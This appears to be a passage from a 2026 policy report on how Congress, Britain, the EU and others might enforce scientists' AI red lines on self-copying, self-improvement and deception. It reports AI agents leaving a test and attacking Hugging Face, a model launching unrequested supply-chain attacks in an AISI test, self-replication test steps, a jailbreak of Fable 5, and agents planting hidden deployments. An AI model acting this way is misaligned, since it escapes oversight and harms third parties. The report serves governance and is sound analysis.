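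Scientists could influence the rules if the bill passed. The new under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to take public comments first. In its comments, IDAIS could propose a threshold for self-copying and a test for it. If the under secretary adopted the threshold, every large developer would have to include it in its framework.

### From a ceiling to a floor

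Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the clause's targets. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended a single national standard as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

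Safety groups had attacked preemption in the June draft. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a ceiling on state legislation instead of a floor. If Congress set weak rules and then failed to update them, states could not fill the gap.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill with floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state could not excuse companies from the federal deadline. Some comparisons would be harder. A court might have to decide whether a yearly audit that the company cannot influence protects people better than a review every six months by a verifier the company hires.

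The change to floor preemption matters more for existing state laws than for a state ban on a capability. Even the July version might have let California ban the release of self-copying models, because a ban is not a rule about transparency, audits or reports, but a developer would probably have challenged the ban. Under floor preemption, California would have a much stronger defense, since a ban is clearly more protective than a reporting rule.

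Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. The first Beijing line covers this kind of work, but the new version would let companies continue it as long as they disclosed it and allowed audits.

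With the rewrite, the bill could lose support from industry and the White House. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor would not provide.

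Trump may therefore demand stronger preemption in return for his signature. That would be a poor exchange for supporters of red lines while he is president, because they would give up state laws that already require companies to report incidents and get an emergency power that his commerce secretary might never use.

### A kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a covered system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The cybersecurity agency CISA could change these definitions.

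The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended system conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also includes "interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system's "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from whatever monitors it. Neither of these last two requires deaths or damage, and both are close to the Beijing lines on power seeking and deception. A company that ignored an order could be liable for up to $20 million a day, and asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order.

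*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". If someone discovered that a model could evade shutdown, the secretary could not use the power until the model had done so.

The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may exclude cases like the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs, so the secretary could argue that the exception no longer applied. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company would rely on that phrase to claim the exception.

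A kill switch also works only on computers that the company controls, so it cannot stop a model that people have downloaded or copies that a model has made of itself elsewhere. It is reliable only if models also stay within something like the Beijing red line on replication.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a far stricter bill on 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would mandate that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would enforce the ban.

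This is the federal bill closest to a red line because it applies before release, concerns what a system can do, and makes no exception for the system's benefits. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though Trump could comply without much effort.

Its weakness is its definition of superintelligence, which would include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition doesn't list the tasks or set a passing score, so a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. The alternative definition covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". That describes the danger well, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it.

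The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists criteria that testers could apply more easily, including an AI's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Each resembles an item on the Beijing list. A ban on these abilities, each with its own test, would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence.

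The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. The pause is the part of the bill most vulnerable to the argument that the US must not fall behind China in AI. When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a more specific ban. According to Crowell & Moring, his Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards exists. This ban is close to the first Beijing line. It could be easier to define than the Sanders ban because it covers a single capability, but Khanna would still have to specify how much AI help turns ordinary research into recursive self-improvement.

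### Scientists and members of Congress

Scientists have had more success with Congress than with the Trump administration. In July 2023 Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley, who later wrote the evaluation bill. Bengio and Russell helped start IDAIS that autumn. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, briefed members in September 2026.

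Some of the scientists' language has appeared in the bills. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a moratorium on new data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a call by Hinton, Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Less than six months later Sanders proposed his own prohibition. The Hugging Face attack, which he cited in September, may have influenced him as much as the scientists did.

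Supporters of AI red lines will have more people to take a proposal to in the new Congress. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and three co-chairs, including Moran. They plan to write bills and to assess the causes of AI failures with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. The caucus has no legal powers, but its members can introduce a red line as a bill, which CAISI staff cannot do. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, was elected to the House and wants federal rules on catastrophic risk.

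Members of Congress would probably be less receptive to a dialogue with Chinese participants than to Hinton. Both parties demanded tighter controls on chip sales to China throughout November, and a member might not want to sponsor a text that Chinese scientists helped to draft. The American participants could present the same limit on their own.

### How many Republicans each step needs

CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* projects a House of 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans, leaving out the two Louisiana seats. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

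| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate once debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won both runoffs in Louisiana, they would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30 to override a veto. Each Democrat who votes no raises that number by one. Absences lower the number of votes needed to override a veto or approve a treaty, because both require two thirds of those voting. They don't lower the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

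Winning four Republican senators is a realistic target for a modest bill. Hawley has already written one AI bill with Blumenthal and another, on liability for hacking by AI agents, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Overriding a veto would be much harder because it would take about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of the Republican senators. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a tenth of the House Republicans needed for an override.

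A bill that Trump will sign therefore needs four Republicans, while one that he won't sign needs 41 across the two houses to override his veto. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), but he has since told CBS that he would work with Democrats on AI safeguards. He is more likely to accept a narrow limit on one or two capabilities, perhaps attached to the defence bill, than the pause that Sanders wants.

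Democrats could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending, so Democrats could use it to fund more testers, but it would be poorly suited to passing a ban. Trump could still veto the bill.

All the bills now before Congress expire when the new one convenes on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

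### What the majority can do alone

From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. They can block any federal statute that would override state AI laws, so California's law and its successors should be safe from Congress until at least January 2029, unless Democrats accept an override in exchange for something else. Courts could still strike the laws down.

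They can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand the incident records that California keeps confidential, or the government's unpublished framework for testing models. It could also follow up on the questions members asked in August about CAISI's missing reports.

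Companies are more likely to comply with a subpoena than the White House, which can claim executive privilege. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. A House lawsuit to enforce the subpoena could take years.

Members of Congress could question the companies about several of the Beijing lines at a hearing. They could ask each chief executive to say under oath whether the company's models can copy themselves to outside computers, how its staff tested for this and what result would make it withhold a model. The answers would give scientists evidence that federal testers no longer publish. The answers would also commit the companies to a public position, and an executive who knowingly lied about the results could face prosecution.

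It is less clear which committee would do this. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands. Without a special panel, a red-line bill would probably have to pass through several committees. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two, and it would have had to pass through both.

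The House could pass a ban on a specific capability with Democratic votes alone. The ban would have no legal force unless the Senate and the president agreed, but a recorded vote would show how many House Republicans support such a limit.

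## Allied governments and the limits of their influence over US developers

Trump can veto a bill from Congress, but not a European law or a British test report. Officials in London and Brussels also take loss of control over AI seriously, so they may be more receptive than Washington to a draft red line from scientists. But the leading developers are American. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries.

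Allied governments have to influence companies that build their models in the United States. They can test those models with the developers' consent, set conditions for selling them in Europe, or jointly ask for common limits.

### British access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's partner in testing Kimi K3, depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, because British law doesn't oblige developers to hand over their models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it has "long-standing arrangements" with major developers (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies also benefit from the testing. In June 2026, Anthropic defended its Fable 5 model by pointing out that AISI, the US government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's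 safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

In September Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It released Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month to approved American organisations only. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the White House had asked for this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had reportedly already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

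The suspicion soon seemed more plausible. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, shortly before its release in early September, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim.

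On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The exact terms are unknown because the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (The Business Times).

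AISI therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, the White House to get access. Either can withdraw consent without changing a law, and Britain's only remedy was to lobby. This could make AISI reluctant to publish results that embarrass Washington or a company, but there is no obvious sign that it has. AISI published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and it released findings on Astra on 28 September, during the dispute over access.

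### What AISI's tests add

The Astra findings are directly relevant to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that AISI put the model in a full simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against targets outside the scope of the test without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

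CAISI's published simulation measured how far a model could get when someone told it to attack. AISI's result also concerns what a model does without instructions, which is closer to loss of control. It doesn't show that the public version of Astra would behave this way, because that version has its classifiers on. Neither result shows how much damage a real attack would do. But a more than fourfold increase between two models from the same company is a good reason to repeat the test on every new model.

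AISI has also built a test for the red line on self-replication. RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four parts of self-replication: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when testers used only the hardest versions. It could rent simulated cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. AISI concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

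That conclusion predates AISI's December 2025 report that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. A high average doesn't prove that a model can replicate, since one missing step could stop it, though it might get past an identity check by persuading a person to help. Even so, dividing the ability into steps gives officials something to set a threshold on, which the Beijing text did not.

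AISI can measure a model against such a threshold and publish the result, but it has no power to stop a release. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to amend a British cyber security bill to make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. The amendment would not restrict what American developers build.

### The EU's duties for frontier models

The European Union can do more because it has a market of about 450 million people and a law, the AI Act, that applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, which gives the EU part of the registration system that the scientists requested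 in Beijing.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have also had to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act does have outright bans, in its "unacceptable risk" tier, but they cover uses of AI such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, and include none of the five Beijing lines.

The red lines enter EU rules through a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio, who helped start IDAIS, chaired one of their working groups. This is probably the clearest case of an IDAIS participant helping to write rules that a government can enforce.

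Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: loss of control, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among its possible sources. All five subjects from Beijing appear in the code, including the two that are hardest to locate in American policy.

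A signatory has to sort dangerous capabilities into measurable tiers, state in advance which risks it will accept, and leave a margin for error. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before continuing, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. This works much like a red line, except that the company decides where to put it. California also lets companies set their own limits, but in Europe a company's framework has to satisfy a regulator. The act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can object to a limit it considers too loose.

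OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the EU AI Act, but has to prove in another way that it complies.

### The Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may negotiate first, and can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

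A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A fine of that size could affect whether a company releases a model.

A panel of independent scientific experts can formally alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to Europe, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. An outside researcher could bring the panel evidence that a model crosses the Beijing red line on replication. No American office has a comparable procedure.

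The Commission may have to use these powers on models whose home government also wants to control access. In the spring of 2026, before the Commission could demand access, EU officials negotiated with Anthropic for weeks for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it in early June, and that the EU lost it days later because of an American order. The Commission now has a legal right to evaluate such a model if it is on the European market, but the developer might have to break American law to comply.

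The Commission has pursued AI companies under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X under the EU's law on online platforms, over sexualised images produced by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* mentions this case when discussing proposals to ban models that can generate images of child abuse. The investigation shows that the Commission is willing to challenge a politically connected American company. But officials could see the harmful images for themselves, while a dangerous capability may be visible only to a tester with deep access to the model.

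The act also mostly does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use affects neither its customers nor people's rights. Loss of control may begin during such use. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. The code partly closes this gap, because signatories promise to assess risks before release and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A company could still argue that the Commission has no authority over an incident with a model the company never offered in Europe.

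### The institutes' network and the UN

The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in 2024 and first chaired, survived the change of administration. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As with CAISI, the new name dropped the word "safety" but the testing continued. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

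The members' joint tests have moved closer to the red lines. In July 2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, whereas the first exercise had covered general knowledge and languages. The members also try to avoid duplicating work. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, an adviser to Canada's institute told a September 2025 panel that the institute had chosen synthetic content because others had neglected it. At the same event, officials and researchers from Singapore and from Tsinghua University wanted partners to review their research. One institute could thus develop a replication test and others could check it, even though China is not a member of the network.

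However, its testers need access to the newest models, which the network cannot provide. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary under Obama, urges Washington to revive safety reviews through the network, including reviews of the most advanced models. His proposal would give allies more reliable access than Britain has now, but only if the administration were willing to grant it.

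The United Nations has a wider membership but even less control over developers. All 193 member states took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers of the Global Call had hoped the meeting would produce an agreed list of red lines. Tanner and colleagues instead describe a meeting about four broad themes: the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Some participants in a later discussion found the meeting mildly encouraging, and others found it abstract.

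Preparations for the dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This matters for a red line because a government with few computers and engineers may care more about getting AI than about limiting it. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. An official at that level was unlikely to negotiate a limit.

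The UN's scientific panel, led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This may make the report more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but someone else will have to propose the limits. The dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and so far has no mandate to meet after that.

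### Middle powers acting together

Many proposals for acting without Washington concern "middle powers", countries with economic weight but without a superpower's freedom to act alone. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on such countries to work together and said cooperation among democracies on AI could spare them a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests using the UN dialogue as a basis for regional and middle-power cooperation. The proposal has two modest aims, to build AI with limited resources and to prepare for a shared crisis.

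A coalition would have an advantage over a single country because companies can respond to strict rules by leaving. At a London meeting in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from national AI institutes and frontier companies, discussed red lines. The Future Society's summary records ideas such as banning models from updating their own weights in real time and denying them direct access to the hardware that runs them. It also lists companies' threats to withdraw services as a major political obstacle. A developer could afford to leave one small market, but leaving would cost it far more if Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea all adopted the same limit.

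Some middle powers also control things that American developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could demand safety rules in return for exports, though no allied government has proposed this. Washington could retaliate by restricting the American parts the machines need. The London participants thought that a universal red line on loss of control would need coordination between the United States and China.

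US allies disagree among themselves. Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the September request for mandatory testing that 21 countries and the Commission supported. Prime Minister Andy Burnham would rather make Britain an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). He plans to pursue this when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 suits the proposal because both the United States and China are members, but it works by consensus, so Trump could block a strong text.

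In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's rival organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country frustrated with Washington could join, but any influence it gained would be greater over Chinese developers than over American ones.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the administration showed how quickly it could cut allies off. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair software flaws.

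Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the company had not agreed. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls.

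The order took effect immediately and covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Export law can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

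The administration argued that a model this good at hacking needs reliable safeguards. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that "some things are simply more important" than revenue and stock market valuations, as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

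Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison is the right one, since a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help from a model already on the market. The government published no evidence that Fable 5 had given anyone more help than such models would. It might have had secret evidence, but the letter contained no details, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

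Allied governments objected to the cutoff. The European Commission said that security was a shared concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. Kerry reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the episode had made the administration's AI export strategy irrelevant.

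At the G7 summit a few days later, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned that access would then become a privilege. A partner country might hesitate to restrict an American model for fear of losing access to the next one.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had to keep negotiating foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

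The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an order stating that it authorised no mandatory licence for new models. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release in response to a similar request, but objected that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*).

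In this episode the Commerce Department used export law to take a dangerous model off the market within hours, though no statute gives officials a general power to do so. It could use the same law against a model that crossed a red line. But export law restricts foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company with better identity checks could keep offering a dangerous model to Americans. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

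Export controls on software have a poor record. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, and the technology spread anyway. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out that frontier models differ because companies run them on their own servers and can cut users off. That control would end if someone stole the weights, a risk that keeping British testers out does not reduce. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that the companies' security could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing them.

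### Pressure on European rules

The administration has also tried to change European law, mostly through trade pressure. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August Trump widened the threat to include restrictions on exports of American chips, and in November Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

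In December 2025 the pressure extended to individuals, when the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. The department accused them of censoring Americans through rules on social media. The bans did not concern frontier AI, but an official deciding whether to recall an American model would have reason to take them into account.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. Washington may have influenced this, but ASML, Airbus and other European companies had also asked for a delay. The duties on frontier models stayed in place, and the Commission got its enforcement powers on schedule. The postponed duties are the part of the act that matters least to the Beijing lines.

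Europe is also under less visible pressure because it needs American technology. Less than two weeks after the suspension began, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. Its members need American cooperation, which gives them a reason to avoid a fight over a single model. But the suspension also strengthened the desire to depend less on the US. Brussels had just proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to make Europe less dependent on foreign decisions, and Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build national AI. If these projects succeed, allied governments will have more developers of their own to regulate, but also more companies lobbying against regulation.

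### Do foreign rules change what companies do in America?

Foreign regulators have sometimes changed US developers' products for users worldwide. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there. Within weeks OpenAI let users worldwide opt out of having their conversations used to train its models, and service in Italy resumed. The company may have planned the opt-out anyway, but the timing suggests the Italian order at least hastened it.

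Frontier models are so expensive to train that a company would rather build one than several, so if European rules led it to train out a tendency to deceive testers, American users would get the safer model too. Similarly, a restriction on foreigners led to the suspension of Fable 5 for Americans as well, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. European standards can also enter American law through California, which requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks take account of international standards.

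It is harder to show that the code of practice has changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it before their agents broke into other companies' systems. That is evidence against relying on the code, although the Commission could not fine anyone at the time.

Companies can also release a separate version in Europe, or not release there at all. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its image-capable models from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. After the outcry over Grok's images in January 2026, xAI applied some restrictions to all users and others only in places where the images were illegal. Companies can easily vary filters, user checks and release dates by country.

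The reach of a European red line depends on what it requires a developer to change. If Europe required developers to test whether a model can copy itself, they could use the results everywhere. If it banned the sale of models that can copy themselves, a developer might remove the ability or sell the model only outside Europe. The ban might not apply at all to a model that a company kept for its own research in California, even though an escaped copy could still reach computers in Europe.

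## Choosing a route: one red line worked through

The first Beijing line rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. It is a useful line to follow from office to office because it covers both models that copy themselves to other people's computers, which hardly anyone wants, and AI that helps build better AI, which every leading developer wants.

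### Why weapons are easier

Scientists who propose a red line on weapons start with three advantages. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons, the Trump administration already wants models tested for them, and no honest customer needs help with a pathogen. A line on self-copying has only the last of these advantages, and a line on self-improvement has none.

Developers already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean better models, and Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. But a red line at "AI helps to improve AI" would ban normal work at every frontier company.

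According to The Future Society, the experts who discussed red lines in London in December 2025 noted that self-improvement had already begun and that it increases by degrees, so any threshold would look arbitrary. For example, a company might begin by letting a model write code that engineers review. Later the model might choose and run the experiments, and eventually train its own successor with only formal approval from a manager.

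The London group's proposed ban on models that update their own weights in real time is easy to state, but it covers only one method of self-improvement. A model could train a stronger successor without changing its own weights. The Beijing text covers that case because it includes the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

"Approval and assistance" is just as hard to define. Read literally, the phrase requires both, so a laboratory whose AI did all the research would cross the line even if a manager approved every step. The text doesn't specify how much assistance is enough. The London participants expected governments and companies to claim that superficial oversight satisfies the rule, on the grounds that everyone benefits if America wins the race with China.

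### A test for copying

Britain's RepliBench already divides self-copying into steps that testers can score. To turn those scores into a limit, someone still has to decide how many attempts a model gets. Suppose that copying takes four steps and that a model succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all four in one attempt is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰, or about 75 percent. A limit that only requires a model to fail most of the time would therefore offer little protection from a model that can try again, or from hundreds of agents trying at once.

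A threshold also has to specify where the copy goes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how AI agents doing development work might plant malware in a company's own infrastructure and set up an unauthorised deployment there. A test that looks only for copies on outside computers would miss that deployment. It would also miss the connection between the two halves of the Beijing line, since an agent with access to the training systems could use a hidden copy to work on its successor.

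A reasonable draft might therefore bar a developer from releasing a model, or giving it unsupervised access to the company's own computers, if the model completes a standard copying test even once in a fixed number of attempts. The developer would have to remove the skill or improve the safeguards before trying again. Companies could comply at modest cost because they would lose nothing that customers pay for.

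### A speed limit for self-improvement

The most concrete published rule on self-improvement comes from a developer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The exact commitment, quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, has four parts:

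- The trigger is the end of training.
- The rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities".
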